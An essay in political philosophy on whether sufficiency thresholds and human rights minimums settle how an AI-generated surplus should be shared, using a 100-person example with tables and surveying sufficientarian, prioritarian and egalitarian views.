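# Sufficiency floors and the distribution of AI's gains above them

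## What a minimum guarantee settles and what it leaves open

A sufficiency floor is a level of income, goods or welfare below which nobody should fall. Human rights treaties contain such floors, and so do many theories of distributive justice, which concern who should have what. A floor does not by itself determine who gets what is left once everyone has reached it. This matters little in a poor society, where providing the minimum uses up most of what there is. But if advanced AI produced far more than was needed to meet everyone's basic needs, the people who direct or own the AI could meet those needs and still keep most of the gains.

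Suppose an AI system directs the yearly output of a community of 100 people. The output is 1,000 units, and each person needs 5 units to reach the minimum. One of the 100, the controller, directs the AI and could keep what it produces. Outside this example, a controller may also be a firm or a state. The first three rows of the table divide the same 1,000 units in different ways, and the last row applies A's rule to a larger output.

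| Distribution | Each of the 99 others | Controller | Total | Controller's share as a multiple of another person's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 505 | 1,000 | 101 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 208 | 1,000 | 26 |
| A's rule, larger output | 5 | 9,505 | 10,000 | 1,901 |

Every row meets the minimum, because everyone has at least the threshold of 5 units. Bringing all 100 people up to that threshold takes 500 units, leaving a surplus of 500. In A the controller takes the whole surplus, in B all 100 people share it equally, and in C the 99 others receive 297 units of it and the controller 203. When output grows to 10,000 units, the minimum still takes 500, which is a twentieth of output instead of half, so growth enlarges the surplus, whose distribution the minimum does not determine.

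What a unit measures, which philosophers call the currency of justice, is a separate choice. Candidates include income, welfare (how well a person's life goes) and capabilities (what a person is able to do and be). The choice affects who counts as having enough. A person who needs a wheelchair and a carer may have the same income as a neighbour and still be unable to leave the house. The case does not specify a currency, so that disputes about the surplus stay separate from disputes about measurement.

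Sufficientarians give special importance to having enough. Everyone is at or above 5 in A, B and C, so sufficientarians who also hold that justice requires nothing further (the negative thesis) object to none of them. Prioritarians, who think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, rank B first, C second and A last. Egalitarians, who think it matters in itself how people fare relative to one another, give the same ranking unless something such as the controller's own effort or sacrifice justifies the larger share. Those who care only about aggregate welfare rank all three equally if a unit does the same good whoever receives it, and prefer B if an extra unit does less good to someone who already has hundreds.

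The prioritarian and the egalitarian agree here only because the total is fixed. If someone destroyed the controller's extra 500 units in A, leaving everybody with 5, an egalitarian would think the result was better in one respect, but a prioritarian would not.

### Human rights as thresholds

The best-known minimum guarantee is Article 25 of the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948). It entitles everyone to an adequate standard of living, meaning one that keeps their household healthy and well, and it mentions food, clothing, housing, medical care and social services. This is a threshold in a fairly exact sense, because an official can check whether it is met by examining a person's food, housing and care, without asking what anyone else has. The controller's 505 units are therefore irrelevant to whether the right is met. Some other rights in the Declaration, such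 as equal pay for equal work in Article 23, do require comparing people, but only in a particular respect, and they do not cover the whole division of wealth.

The United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966) made similar guarantees binding on the states that joined it. The United Nations' *General comment No. 3* (1990), written by the committee of experts that monitors the treaty, explains that every state, whatever its wealth, has a minimum core obligation to ensure "minimum essential levels of each of the rights". A state is, on the face of it, in breach if a significant number of its people lack essential food, primary health care, basic shelter or the most basic education. It can cite a lack of resources as a defence only if it shows that it has made every effort to use all available resources to meet these obligations first. That defence would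 fail in an economy whose output is twice the cost of the floor, and no state would need it in distribution A, provided that 5 units cover the essentials.

These two documents set different thresholds, since an adequate standard of living requires more than freedom from hunger and homelessness. Either threshold can also change. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that what people can claim as a basic right depends partly on the technology of their time, so better medicine or teaching could raise the level of health and education everyone is entitled to. But they describe the human rights claim to benefit from technology as "capped", meaning that it is very strong while needs go unmet and ends once people's rights are fulfilled. If an advance in medicine raised the threshold in the example from 5 to 7, A would fail the test, but a division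 giving 7 to each of the 99 and 307 to the controller would pass.

Philosophers dispute whether human rights have to be modest in this way. Some hold that they should be few and undemanding, concerned with avoiding the worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights* entry treats this minimalism as a recommendation about what international human rights ought to be. It is not part of the definition of human rights, since a very long and ambitious list of them would not be contradictory.

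### Where the law reaches above the minimum

The Covenant requires more than its minimum core. Article 2(1) obliges each state to take steps "to the maximum of its available resources" towards the full realization of the rights. Lawyers call this progressive realization, and the United Nations committee took it to mean that states must move towards the goal as quickly and effectively as possible and fully justify any deliberate step backwards. The committee also read "available resources" to cover both resources within a state and help from abroad. That broad wording suggests that a government could not disregard a controller's output merely because it is outside the public budget, though the committee did not work out how far the duty reaches into private holdings.

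Progressive realization can distinguish A from C. Suppose that 5 units secure only the minimum core and that an adequate standard of living requires 8. Bringing everyone to 8 takes 800 units, and the community has 1,000. A state that settled for A would fall short of full realization despite having the means to achieve it. The obligation doesn't provide a reason to choose between B and C, because it concerns how fast a state approaches a target, and both reach it. The main exception is a right whose target has no fixed level, such as the Article 12 right to the "highest attainable standard" of health, which rises with what medicine can do.

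Article 11(1) goes further by adding, after the right to an adequate standard of living, a right "to the continuous improvement of living conditions". Hohmann (2020), in *The Forgotten Right to Continuous Improvement of Living Conditions in Article 11(1)*, traced the clause to debates in the UN Commission on Human Rights in May 1951. Eleanor Roosevelt, representing the United States, had proposed a right to improved standards of living. The Yugoslav delegate supplied the word "continuous" to make the article "dynamic". The Commission kept the phrase by six votes to five, with seven abstentions.

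Delegates immediately saw a problem with the word "everyone". The British delegate noted that a minority of the world's people already lived adequately, if not excessively well. In 1957 the Belgian representative argued that people outside the most deprived groups could hardly claim continuous improvement at that stage, but accepted the text because the Covenant was meant for the very long term. Read literally, the clause entitles the controller to improvement as much as anyone else. The philosopher Lars Löfquist concluded from such problems that the drafters had overreached and that a right to reach a certain minimum is enough. Hohmann and Goldblatt (2021) set out his objection in *Introduction* while defending the clause.

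Practice has moved toward Löfquist's view. Hohmann found that the monitoring committee asked states in 1991 whether living conditions had improved continuously for the entire population, and if not, for which groups. In its 2009 guidelines, the committee instead asked, under the same right, about national poverty lines and anti-poverty programmes. Critics, including the historian Samuel Moyn, have faulted social rights for being limited to sufficiency in this way.

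Read literally, the clause rules out a tenfold rise in output that leaves the 99 at 5 units, because their living conditions would not improve. But a small rise would satisfy it, since it requires only that people's conditions improve over time and doesn't limit the gap between them. If each of the 99 received 6 of the 10,000 units, they would be a fifth better off, and the controller would have nearly 1,568 times as much as any of them.

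The committee came closer to a distributive rule in its 1991 comment on housing, which Hohmann quotes, by saying that policy should not be designed to benefit already advantaged groups "at the expense of others". Whether A's rule violates this depends on the baseline. The controller's gain leaves the 99 no worse off than they were before, but it leaves each of them 5 units worse off than they could have been under B, and 95 units worse off once output reaches 10,000.

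### Three readings of silence about the surplus

A minimum guarantee mostly leaves open how to divide the surplus once everyone is secure. This omission can be interpreted in three ways.

- **Permission:** the norm allows any division of the surplus, so the controller may choose A.
- **Indifference:** the norm ranks all divisions that respect the minimum as equally good, so nothing makes B better than A.
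- **Deferral:** the norm gives no verdict on the surplus and leaves the matter to some other principle or procedure.

A person can accept permission without accepting indifference, though the two are easily confused. They may think that the controller is entitled to choose A but that choosing B would be better, just as most people think that giving to charity is good but optional. Indifference rules out the judgment that choosing B would be better, because on that view B is no improvement on A.

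Logicians who study norms have long distinguished explicit permission from the absence of a prohibition. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) calls the first a strong permission, which a norm must expressly grant and which cannot be derived from the absence of a prohibition. It calls the second a weak permission. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) illustrates the difference with a set of rules that allow both keeping a cat and not keeping one, and that don't mention bobcats. The rules express an equal preference between the two cat options but no preference about bobcats, and it would be an error to treat having no preference as having an equal one.

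Getting from the minimum to distribution A would require the same error. The argument for A starts from the premise that A gives everyone at least 5 units and concludes that the controller may justly choose A. It needs a further premise, that the controller may justly choose any distribution that gives everyone at least 5. The permissive reading states this premise directly. Indifference implies it, given the modest assumption that a person may choose any option if no other is better. Deferral does not imply it, because on that reading the minimum is a necessary condition of a just distribution, and A has met only one of an unknown number of conditions. A would then be unjust under a prioritarian or egalitarian principle for the surplus, but might be just under a strong enough theory of ownership. In either case the verdict would come from that further principle, and the controller could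 not cite the minimum in its support.

Philosophers who defend sufficiency divide along the same line. In *Why not More Equality?*, Vandamme distinguishes indifference towards inequalities above the threshold from agnosticism about them. Harry Frankfurt, an early defender of sufficiency, was indifferent because he thought such inequalities were not unjust. Liam Shields, who is agnostic, holds that our reasons for benefiting people change once they have enough (the shift thesis) but leaves open which principle applies after that. Vandamme calls Shields's view a partial theory of justice that is legitimate but needs a complement.

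Vandamme also suggests practical motives for stopping at the threshold, such as the urgency of deprivation and the ease of winning agreement. Some people assume, mistakenly in Vandamme's view, that the question of the surplus will never arise because securing enough for all will take centuries. They could no longer use this as an excuse if an AI could pay for everyone's minimum with a twentieth of output. Vandamme warns that people who stand to gain from inequality above the threshold have reason to distrust their own conviction that others are owed only enough. This warning applies to the controller, since no one else in the example stands to gain more.

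The human rights documents fit deferral best. Neither the United Nations Declaration nor the United Nations Covenant grants the surplus to whoever controls it. The right to own property in Article 17 of the Declaration comes closest, but it forbids only arbitrary deprivation and leaves open how much anyone may come to own. Article 5(2) of the Covenant bars states from cutting back fundamental rights that exist elsewhere in their law on the pretext that the Covenant recognizes them to a lesser extent or omits them. That provision does not cover distribution in general, but it shows the drafters trying to prevent states from treating an omission as permission.

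The United Nations committee described the Covenant as "neutral" between economic systems, including socialist and capitalist ones, provided that the system is democratic and respects all human rights. Given that condition, the neutrality is more naturally read as leaving the choice to a democratic public than as approving every outcome.

International lawyers have had a similar argument about legal silence in general. In 2010 the International Court of Justice advised that Kosovo's declaration of independence broke no rule of international law. Simma (2010), in *Declaration of Judge Simma*, agreed with most of the opinion but objected to its approach, which treats everything not expressly prohibited as having "the same colour of legality". Simma thought the Court could have asked whether the law can be deliberately neutral or silent on a matter, or merely tolerate it.

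### Why minimal norms appeal where people disagree

Anyone who wants an AI system to serve people of many moralities and religions has good reason to start with a minimum, because people who disagree about what makes a society good can still agree that nobody should starve. Vandamme notes that citizens are probably more willing to accept sufficiency than a more demanding ideal of equality. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make a similar choice when they argue that everyone should benefit from advanced technology, including AI. Their human rights argument uses a limited conception of those rights, centred on basic needs and capabilities. They also avoid basing their case for beneficence on act consequentialism (the theory that everyone must always bring about the best overall outcome) because so many people reject it.

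The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard reason for keeping human rights modest, which is that modest standards leave most questions open to democratic decision and allow for differences between countries. This reason assumes that a legislature can decide what the standards leave open. Such a legislature can tax the controller and move the community from A towards C or B. But if the controller alone instructs the AI, a norm that stops at the minimum lets the controller decide what happens to the other 500 units, and the 99 have no say in a matter that the norm was meant to leave to the public.

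## The view that justice asks only that everyone have enough

Harry Frankfurt's essay *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) is the best-known statement of the negative thesis. Frankfurt held that what matters morally is that each person has enough, and that if everyone did, "it would be of no moral consequence whether one had more than others". Benbaji, in *The Doctrine of Sufficiency* (2005), notes that Frankfurt wrote mainly to criticize egalitarianism and never turned the idea into definite rules for distribution. Later philosophers have proposed such rules, but they disagree about who should get help first.

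Frankfurt observed that most people are troubled to see a rich family living near a destitute one, but are hardly bothered by an equal gap between the very rich and the comfortably off. If the gap itself were the problem, it should bother them in both cases. He concluded that they are really objecting to the destitute family having too little.

Frankfurt also thought that comparison distracts people from what they need. How much money a person needs depends on what they care about and how they want to live. People who judge their needs by what others have may chase money that would do nothing for them. On Frankfurt's account, a person has enough money when they are content with what they have, or could reasonably be, because more money would not relieve any remaining dissatisfaction. This standard is much more generous than subsistence.

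Frankfurt put the point more mildly in his later book *On Inequality* (2015), writing that once everyone had enough money, it would be of "no special or deliberate concern" if some had more. He accepted that economic inequality could have bad effects, for instance on politics, but denied that it is bad in itself.

### Compassion and the super-rich

Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, arrived at a threshold after first looking for a version of prioritarianism without one. If every benefit counts for something, however well off its recipient, then enough small benefits to the well off will outweigh large benefits to the badly off. Crisp imagines a scale on which raising someone's welfare from 1 to 2 counts for 100, and each further step up counts for one less. Relieving the pain of ten people, so that each rises from 1 to 51, counts for 37,750. Giving a very good chocolate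 to each of 15,000 people at level 98 raises each of them by one step, which counts for 3. The total is 45,000, so a prioritarian using these weights must choose giving the chocolates over relieving the pain.

One repair is to make the number of recipients count for less the better off they are. Crisp tested this with his Beverly Hills case, in which ten Rich people have a welfare level of 80 and 10,000 Super-rich people have a level of 90. Fine wine would add 2 to the welfare of everyone in whichever group received it. If numbers count for little enough, the wine goes to the ten Rich, which seemed absurd to Crisp. He added that even if the groups were the same size, there would be no reason to favour the Rich merely because they were worse off.

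Crisp explained why priority disappears at that height by imagining an impartial spectator who enters into everyone's situation and favours nobody. The spectator feels more compassion for people the worse off they are, but only while they are badly off. The spectator would still want to relieve a flourishing person's headache, but out of benevolence. Crisp's Compassion Principle therefore gives absolute priority to non-trivial benefits for people below the threshold, with more weight the worse off they are, and gives no priority to anyone above it.

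The philosopher Larry Temkin criticized the Beverly Hills case. Crisp (2003) replied in *Egalitarianism and Compassion* that the numbers stand for how well people's lives go, and that the case was not meant to describe our own world. This defends the example but makes it harder to apply. In the real Beverly Hills, the numbers would be bank balances, so on this reading a reader's indifference to who gets the wine there is poor evidence for the principle.

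Segall, in *What is the Point of Sufficiency?*, objected that compassion concerns the giver's reasons. If Smith rises above the threshold by striking gold, nobody has shown compassion, yet sufficientarians all think the outcome is better. Segall looked for another value that could explain why and found none. The objection applies only to claims about which outcomes are better, so someone who claims only that people owe each other enough, and no more, can accept it. The question of what the controller owes the 99 is also about what people owe each other.

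### Needs and freedom from duress

Benbaji thought Crisp's spectator needed a reason to stop feeling compassion at one level rather than another, and looked for that reason in the idea of need. Most people accept that meeting one person's need comes before satisfying another person's mere desire. But not every need takes precedence. Bill Gates needs a private jet if he wants to fly around the world at a moment's notice, and nobody thinks that need is urgent. Benbaji proposed that a need matters morally only when the person would become badly off if it went unmet. On this view, anyone who gives needs precedence already relies on a line between being badly off and not.

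Critics object that a tiny improvement cannot make a large moral difference just because it lifts someone over a threshold. Benbaji answered that other moral categories work this way. On a popular view, a being becomes a person once certain capacities are strong enough, so a small increase in them can make killing it murder.

Benbaji also considered two people who have had equally long and happy lives and now need the same life-saving treatment. It could give one of them ten more years or both of them five. Five years each seems fairer, even though both people are above the threshold by any measure of their whole lives. Benbaji replied that needing life-saving treatment makes a person badly off now. So a sufficientarian has to consider how people are doing at particular times as well as over a lifetime.

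Robert Huseby's *Sufficient Autonomy and Satiable Reasons* (2017) describes the logical form these views share. Sufficiency is a satiable principle, meaning its demands can be completely met, whereas a utilitarian can always ask for more utility.

David Axelsen and Lasse Nielsen state the negative thesis without qualification in *Freedom from Duress* (2015): "the requirements of distributive justice are fulfilled when everyone has enough". By freedom from duress they mean freedom from significant pressure against succeeding in the central areas of life. Each area has its own threshold, and doing well in one does not make up for falling short in another. The relevant capabilities include those concerning basic needs and those concerning a person's fundamental interests as a member of a society. Axelsen and Nielsen argue that many inequalities that egalitarians condemn are cases of somebody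 having too little in one of these areas. This makes the negative thesis easier to accept, but it also raises the standard a distribution must meet before the thesis applies.

### Counting people and measuring shortfalls

When not everyone can have enough, sufficientarians need a rule for choosing whom to help, and three are common. Let x be what a person has and T the threshold. Anyone below the threshold has a shortfall of T − x, and everyone else has a shortfall of zero.

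- The headcount rule maximizes the number of people for whom x is at least T.
- The total shortfall rule minimizes the sum of everyone's shortfalls.
- The absolute priority rule prefers any benefit below T to any benefit above it, and gives more weight below T to people who are worse off.

Frankfurt defended the headcount rule with an example of scarcity. Ten people have 40 units of food or medicine between them, and each needs 5 to live. If they shared equally, each would get 4 and everyone would die, but giving 5 each to eight of them would save those eight. Segall discusses military triage, which follows a similar logic when doctors first treat the soldiers they can quickly return to the fight.

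The headcount rule does worse when people can survive below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5 units, Ana has 4 and Ben has 1.

| Distribution | Ana | Ben | People with enough | Total shortfall | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben's unit goes to Ana | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Two new units go to Ben | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Under the headcount rule, taking Ben's only unit and giving it to Ana is an improvement, and a better one than giving Ben two new units taken from nobody. Counting passes gives schools the same incentive to concentrate on pupils just below the pass mark. By the total shortfall rule, giving Ben the new units is an improvement, but moving his one unit to Ana is neither better nor worse, because her shortfall shrinks by as much as his grows. Under the absolute priority rule, the transfer is wrong because Ben is worse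 off than Ana.

Benbaji rejected the headcount rule because it does not distinguish among people who cannot reach the threshold, even if one will die painfully at ten and another painlessly at twenty. He also rejected the total shortfall rule, under which giving a unit of relief to someone with a violent cancer is no better than giving it to someone with a chronic skin disease. But he did not accept that the worse off always come first. Suppose Alice has five painful years left, Bob has three, and a medicine could give either of them one pain-free year. Benbaji saw no reason to prefer Bob, though he admitted the case was inconclusive. His own rule draws several lines, for instance between a bad life and one not worth living, and gives people more priority the more lines they fall below.

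*Sufficientarianism* (Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani, 2022) measures well-being from 0 to 1 and proves that a complete and consistent ranking of distributions satisfies four conditions if and only if it is the headcount rule. Two of the conditions are standard. Making some people better off and nobody worse off never lowers a distribution's rank, and people who fare equally well in two distributions do not affect the comparison between them. A third requires that, for some level of well-being, it is better for everyone to be exactly at that level than for one person to fall below it while all the others share an equal level, however high.

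The remaining condition, absolute individual improvement, applies when one distribution already ranks above another. If one person in the higher-ranked distribution then rises to the maximum of 1, that distribution cannot fall below the other, however the same person's level changes in the other. Alcantud and colleagues point out that this condition can justify imposing a loss on one person for a minuscule gain to another. The total shortfall rule violates this condition but satisfies the other three, so a sufficientarian who finds the treatment of Ben unacceptable can give up this condition and keep the rest.

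Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026), in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, started from a simpler judgment: whether each person has enough. They showed that any grading system has a threshold structure if it meets three requirements: having more never lowers a person's grade, each grade depends only on what that person has, and the same standard applies to everyone. They used these grades to derive several rankings, including the headcount rule, the total shortfall rule, and a rule that reduces the largest shortfall first. They also noted that a failing grade can serve only to signal that something must be done, with the remedy chosen on egalitarian or utilitarian grounds.

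### Where to put the threshold

The mathematics doesn't determine where the threshold lies. Basili and colleagues note that sufficientarians have said little about how to choose it, and suggest a vote. They prove that some voting procedures, including simple majority rule with an odd number of voters, give nobody a reason to misreport their view, as long as each voter has a favourite threshold and likes other thresholds less the further they are from it.

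Voters would still face a dilemma that Nielsen describes in *Shielding Sufficientarianism from the Shift* (2017). If the threshold is as low as basic needs, the negative thesis implies that the difference between the super-rich and people who are barely fed and housed doesn't matter. If it is as high as contentment, the view puts mild dissatisfaction in the same category as hunger. A very high threshold also leaves almost everyone below it, and if the view gives more weight to the worse off among them, it differs little from ordinary prioritarianism.

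The usual response to this dilemma is to set more than one threshold. Huseby proposed a lower one at basic needs, with strong priority for those beneath it, and an upper one at contentment, above which justice requires nothing more. *Defending Sufficientarianism* (2017) revises the freedom-from-duress account similarly by separating basic needs from social capabilities, so that one group can have some priority over the other. In *What is Wrong with Sufficiency?* (2019), Nielsen accepts that several thresholds can solve the dilemma but concedes that no existing sufficiency view can determine how people above all of them should share burdens. If any one of ten people could pay the full cost of a public service and still have enough, these views provide no objection to charging all of it to the least wealthy of the ten.

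Critics also raise cases in which everybody has enough. Nielsen adapted one from Liam Shields, who prefers the shift thesis. It compares a group of six people who are all at 5 with a group in which five are at 1,000 and the sixth is at 5. If the threshold is 5, the negative thesis gives no reason to prefer the second group, even though nobody in it is worse off. Nielsen defended this result by arguing that the number 1,000 has no clear meaning here. If level 5 already includes good health, a stable income, decent housing, an autonomous life and good schools for one's children, it is hard to imagine a life 200 times better. In 2023 he extended this defence, arguing that the standard counterexamples rely on "empty numbers", which have no content that a sufficientarian would recognize, and on the assumption that value behaves like arithmetic. He granted that this does not prove sufficientarianism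 correct.

The defence works well against examples that use tables of welfare, but less well against the example of a controller with 505 units of output, because output is countable and one person can certainly own a hundred times as much of it as another. Nielsen replies to such cases that critics seldom treat money alone as the currency of justice. But the gains from AI would arrive largely as income, assets and control over machines, and somebody has to decide who gets them.

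### When the minimum absorbs everything above it

In practice, the negative thesis might leave the rich with very little. In *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, Widerquist (2010) assumed that a society can give every healthy person a sufficient income. He also assumed that no amount of spending will protect everyone from the diseases, accidents and crimes that push people below the threshold, though more spending will always help some of them. He argued that if benefits to people above the threshold never outweigh a serious loss to someone below it, society must keep spending on harder and harder cases until nobody has anything above the threshold.

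Widerquist's main example is a speed limit. Lowering it by one mile per hour slightly inconveniences many well-off people and spares a few others death or serious injury. Money can compensate anyone the change makes poor, but not the dead. The same reasoning supports further reductions until the roads are completely safe, cars are gone, or the damage to the economy pushes more people below the threshold than the slower traffic saves. It would also rule out Crisp's chocolates, since delivering them causes accidents.

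Suppose that one of the 99 has an illness for which every extra unit of care and research does some good but no amount is enough. Under absolute priority, the whole surplus of 500 units would go to that person, and the controller would keep 5. An AI that could cure the illness using few resources would end these transfers, whereas one that kept discovering resource-intensive partial treatments would prolong them.

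Widerquist considers several replies. A sufficientarian might apply the principle only to lack of income, but Crisp's own examples involve pain relief, and it is hard to see why the principle should cover poverty but not illness. Adding a higher threshold only moves the point where the maximum takes hold. A sufficientarian could also accept the conclusion, but Widerquist thinks anyone reluctant to do so does not fully believe the negative thesis.

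Another reply is that a speed limit should be judged by the risk it imposes on each driver beforehand, which is tiny and which most drivers would accept for convenience. That may answer the objection about roads, but it doesn't help with a patient who is already ill. The more general solution is to abandon absolute priority. Benbaji rejects absolute priority, and Knight, in *Enough Is Too Much*, recommends weighing sufficiency against other aims. Widerquist thinks that even small benefits above the threshold must have some weight. But then a large enough number of chocolates can once again outweigh the relief of someone's pain.

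### Distribution A and the facts it depends on

If 5 units are enough, then under Axelsen and Nielsen's principle the 99 have no complaint of distributive justice against A, in which the controller has 505. Nor does the controller have one against B, since everyone there has 10. A legislature that taxed away the controller's extra 495 units would not violate the negative thesis. To object to the tax, the controller would need a separate argument, such as one based on a theory of ownership.

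Benbaji would choose between A and B by total welfare, which he says a distributor should maximize among people on the same side of every threshold. Crisp calls this a plausible rule above the threshold. That rule favours B whenever extra income does less good to people who already have a lot.

The verdict also depends on whether 5 units are enough, and most defenders of sufficiency set a higher standard than the human rights documents. Frankfurt's standard is reasonable contentment with one's income. Crisp argued that we still have reason to feel compassion for people whose needs are met, and thought that eighty years of high-quality life would be enough for anyone. A controller who provided only food, shelter and basic medicine could not appeal to either view. Before claiming that everyone has enough, the controller would also have to pay for any extra care that disabled or ill people need.

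The amount that counts as enough must also stay the same as the controller grows richer. If the controller's spending drives up the price of housing or schooling, or if the controller uses wealth to dominate politics, people who had enough may no longer have it, even with the same 5 units. Axelsen and Nielsen would count some of these losses as insufficiency. If none of this happened, they would have no new reason to object if output rose to 10,000 units and the controller's share to 9,505.

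## Views that add equality, priority or an upper limit above the minimum

Paula Casal's *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007) separated Frankfurt's negative thesis from his positive thesis, which stresses the importance of people living above a threshold, free from deprivation. Someone can accept the positive thesis and reject the negative one, and the dispute is mostly about the negative one. Casal observes in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future* (2024) that few authors reject the positive thesis entirely.

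*Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism* quotes Casal's complaint that Frankfurt's position "fails to establish" that the distribution of additional resources stops mattering once everyone has enough. Farrelly (2007), in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, summarizes Casal's conclusion that principles of sufficiency can supplement, but not replace, principles of equality and priority.

### Unfairness among people who have enough

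Casal imagined a hospital that already gives every patient enough medicine, food and comfort. A huge donation then pays for visitors' rooms, delicious meals and the best films, and the administrators arbitrarily give all of these to a few patients. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, uses the case to introduce the indifference objection. Distribution A resembles the hospital case because nobody needs the surplus of 500 units to reach the minimum and all of it goes to one person. But the administrators are dividing a gift meant for the hospital, whereas a controller may claim to own what the AI produces. The case therefore counts against the negative thesis but does not refute a theory of ownership.

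According to the indifference objection, as Shields defined it in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (2012, quoted by Knight), sufficiency principles are "objectionably indifferent to inequalities once everyone has secured enough". The objection also applies to how burdens are shared, a gap in sufficiency views that Nielsen conceded. Suppose that the community in distribution C, where 99 people have 8 units each and the controller has 208, must pay 198 units for a flood barrier. It could charge each of the 99 people 2 units, leaving them with 6 each, or charge the controller all 198, leaving 10. Everyone has at least the minimum of 5 either way, so the negative thesis gives no reason to object to the first tax, which takes a quarter of what the 99 have and nothing from the controller. Vandamme reports that Shields rejects the negative thesis partly because it gives no grounds for condemning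 such regressive policies.

Timmer notes Philipp Kanschik's reply that indifference is compatible with progressive taxation. That is true, but the negative thesis is equally compatible with the tax on the 99.

In *Egalitarianism Defended*, Temkin (2003) answered Crisp's claim that the worse off have priority only when they warrant compassion. He imagined that his two daughters, Andrea and Becky, both have wonderful lives, but Andrea is slightly luckier in everything. Andrea finds a $20 bill on every weekly walk, while Becky, who looks just as carefully, never finds one. Becky is not envious, and nobody would feel compassion for her. Yet if Temkin saw a bill on the path, he would cover it with his foot until Andrea had passed and let Becky find it. He thought fairness was the reason, since Becky is worse off through no fault or choice of her own.

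Parents have special reasons to be even-handed with their children, which might explain some of this reaction. Knight's version of the case removes the family. The only two people in the world are Advantaged, at 999 units of advantage, and Most Advantaged, at 1,000. Knight thinks there is slightly more reason to help Advantaged, and clearly more if the missing unit results from racial discrimination by someone now dead. Huseby had argued that sufficientarians can condemn discrimination as disrespectful conduct. Knight replies that the unfair outcome remains after the conduct is over, and someone could still correct it. Nielsen's complaint about empty numbers applies to a life at level 999, but not to Temkin's $20.

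Richard Arneson objected to the threshold itself. In a passage that Timmer quotes, he argued that a small change in the things that matter morally should not greatly change what people ought to do. Under Crisp's principle, each of the 99 would have absolute priority over the controller for any nontrivial benefit while holding just under 5 units, and no priority when holding 5. Arneson also discussed defining the threshold by "meaningful agency", and argued that agency comes in degrees and that no single degree of it produces demands of justice.

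### Priority for the worse off

Prioritarians avoid the sudden drop by letting the value of a benefit decline gradually as its recipient becomes better off. One simple method, which Knight mentions, is to add up the square roots of each person's advantage. Each extra unit a person receives then raises the total by less than the one before. With a logarithm, the value of extra units declines faster. The table applies both methods to the 100-person community, treating units as the measure of advantage. Scores are comparable only within a column.

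| Distribution | Square-root score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 99√5 + √505 = 243.8 | 99 ln 5 + ln 505 = 165.6 |
| B | 100√10 = 316.2 | 100 ln 10 = 230.3 |
| C | 99√8 + √208 = 294.4 | 99 ln 8 + ln 208 = 211.2 |
| A's rule, output of 10,000 | 99√5 + √9,505 = 318.9 | 99 ln 5 + ln 9,505 = 168.5 |
| Equal shares, output of 10,000 | 100√100 = 1,000 | 100 ln 100 = 460.5 |

Both weightings rank B above C and C above A. Moving one unit from the controller in A to one of the 99 raises the square root of that person's amount by 0.213 and lowers the square root of the controller's by 0.022, so the gain is nearly ten times the loss. The same reasoning supports further transfers until everyone has 10.

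The fourth row is harder for a prioritarian to accept. By the square-root measure, leaving 99 people at the minimum while the controller has 9,505 units is slightly better than giving everyone 10, because the benefit to one very rich person outweighs doubling what everyone else has. The logarithm gives this result only if the controller's holding is a number with 31 digits. Prioritarians who agree about the principle may therefore disagree about whether growth that goes entirely to the controller is better than equality at a lower output. If 10,000 units are available to divide, however, the last row scores far higher on both measures, so a prioritarian would still object to the controller keeping the increase.

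The scores also show how much output a prioritarian would give up for an equal division. Equal shares are better than A if output stays above about 595 units on the square-root measure, or about 524 on the logarithmic one. A prioritarian would still prefer equal shares to A if sharing the surplus discouraged the controller so much that output fell by a third. But that equal division would be worse than C, so an unequal division could be the best one available.

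### Equality and the levelling-down objection

A prioritarian gives the same weight to a person with 8 units whether the neighbours have 8 or 800, but an egalitarian like Temkin also considers what the neighbours have. Temkin imagined Becky finding the money in two worlds, one where everyone else is worse off than the sisters and one where everyone else is better off. Prioritarians must say that her find matters equally in both, because her own level is the same. Temkin thought it mattered more when the others were better off.

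The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has nearly everything. It is 0.495 in A, 0 in B and 0.198 in C. When A's rule applies to 10,000 units, the coefficient rises to 0.94. But on Temkin's egalitarian view, a deserved inequality is not bad at all. He compares a man injured by a falling branch with a man who is equally miserable because of a foolish choice he made freely and with full information. Temkin would feel compassion for both, but a stronger pull to help the first, whose situation is unfair.

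How egalitarians judge A therefore depends on how the controller came to have 505 units. Somebody who built the AI through years of work might deserve more than 10 units. It would be harder to argue that they deserved 505 for that work, and then 9,505 once output had grown with no further effort. If control came from luck or inheritance, even C would be unfair.

Hausman (2014) doubts that the appeal to fairness explains much. Two people enjoy a day's hike, and the happier one also happens to see an eagle. Egalitarians must say that it would have been better if the other hiker had seen it, even if total well-being were the same, and Hausman asks what is bad about the inequality. If "comparatively unfair" only means "unequal", using the phrase doesn't answer him. Temkin's definition adds a little by referring to fault and choice, but someone who sees nothing wrong on the hike cannot learn from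 it why undeserved inequality is bad. The hospital case is easier to judge partly because somebody there decides who gets the luxuries. A controller also decides, so an objection to A need not rest only on the claim that unequal luck is bad.

The levelling-down objection challenges the idea that equality has value in itself. If a fire destroyed the controller's 500 extra units in A, egalitarians would have to count the result as an improvement in one respect. Critics reply that the fire would improve nothing, because it would benefit nobody and leave the controller much worse off. The square-root score fits the critics' view, because the fire would lower it from 243.8 to 223.6.

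Temkin traced much of the levelling-down objection's appeal to what he calls the Slogan, the principle that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone in some respect. He thinks most people reject this principle once they consider a world in which vicious sinners fare better than saints. That world seems worse in one respect than a world in which everyone gets what they deserve, even if the saints are equally well off in both. If so, an outcome can be worse in one respect without being worse for anyone. This leaves room for valuing equality, though someone could accept that desert matters in this way and deny that equality does.

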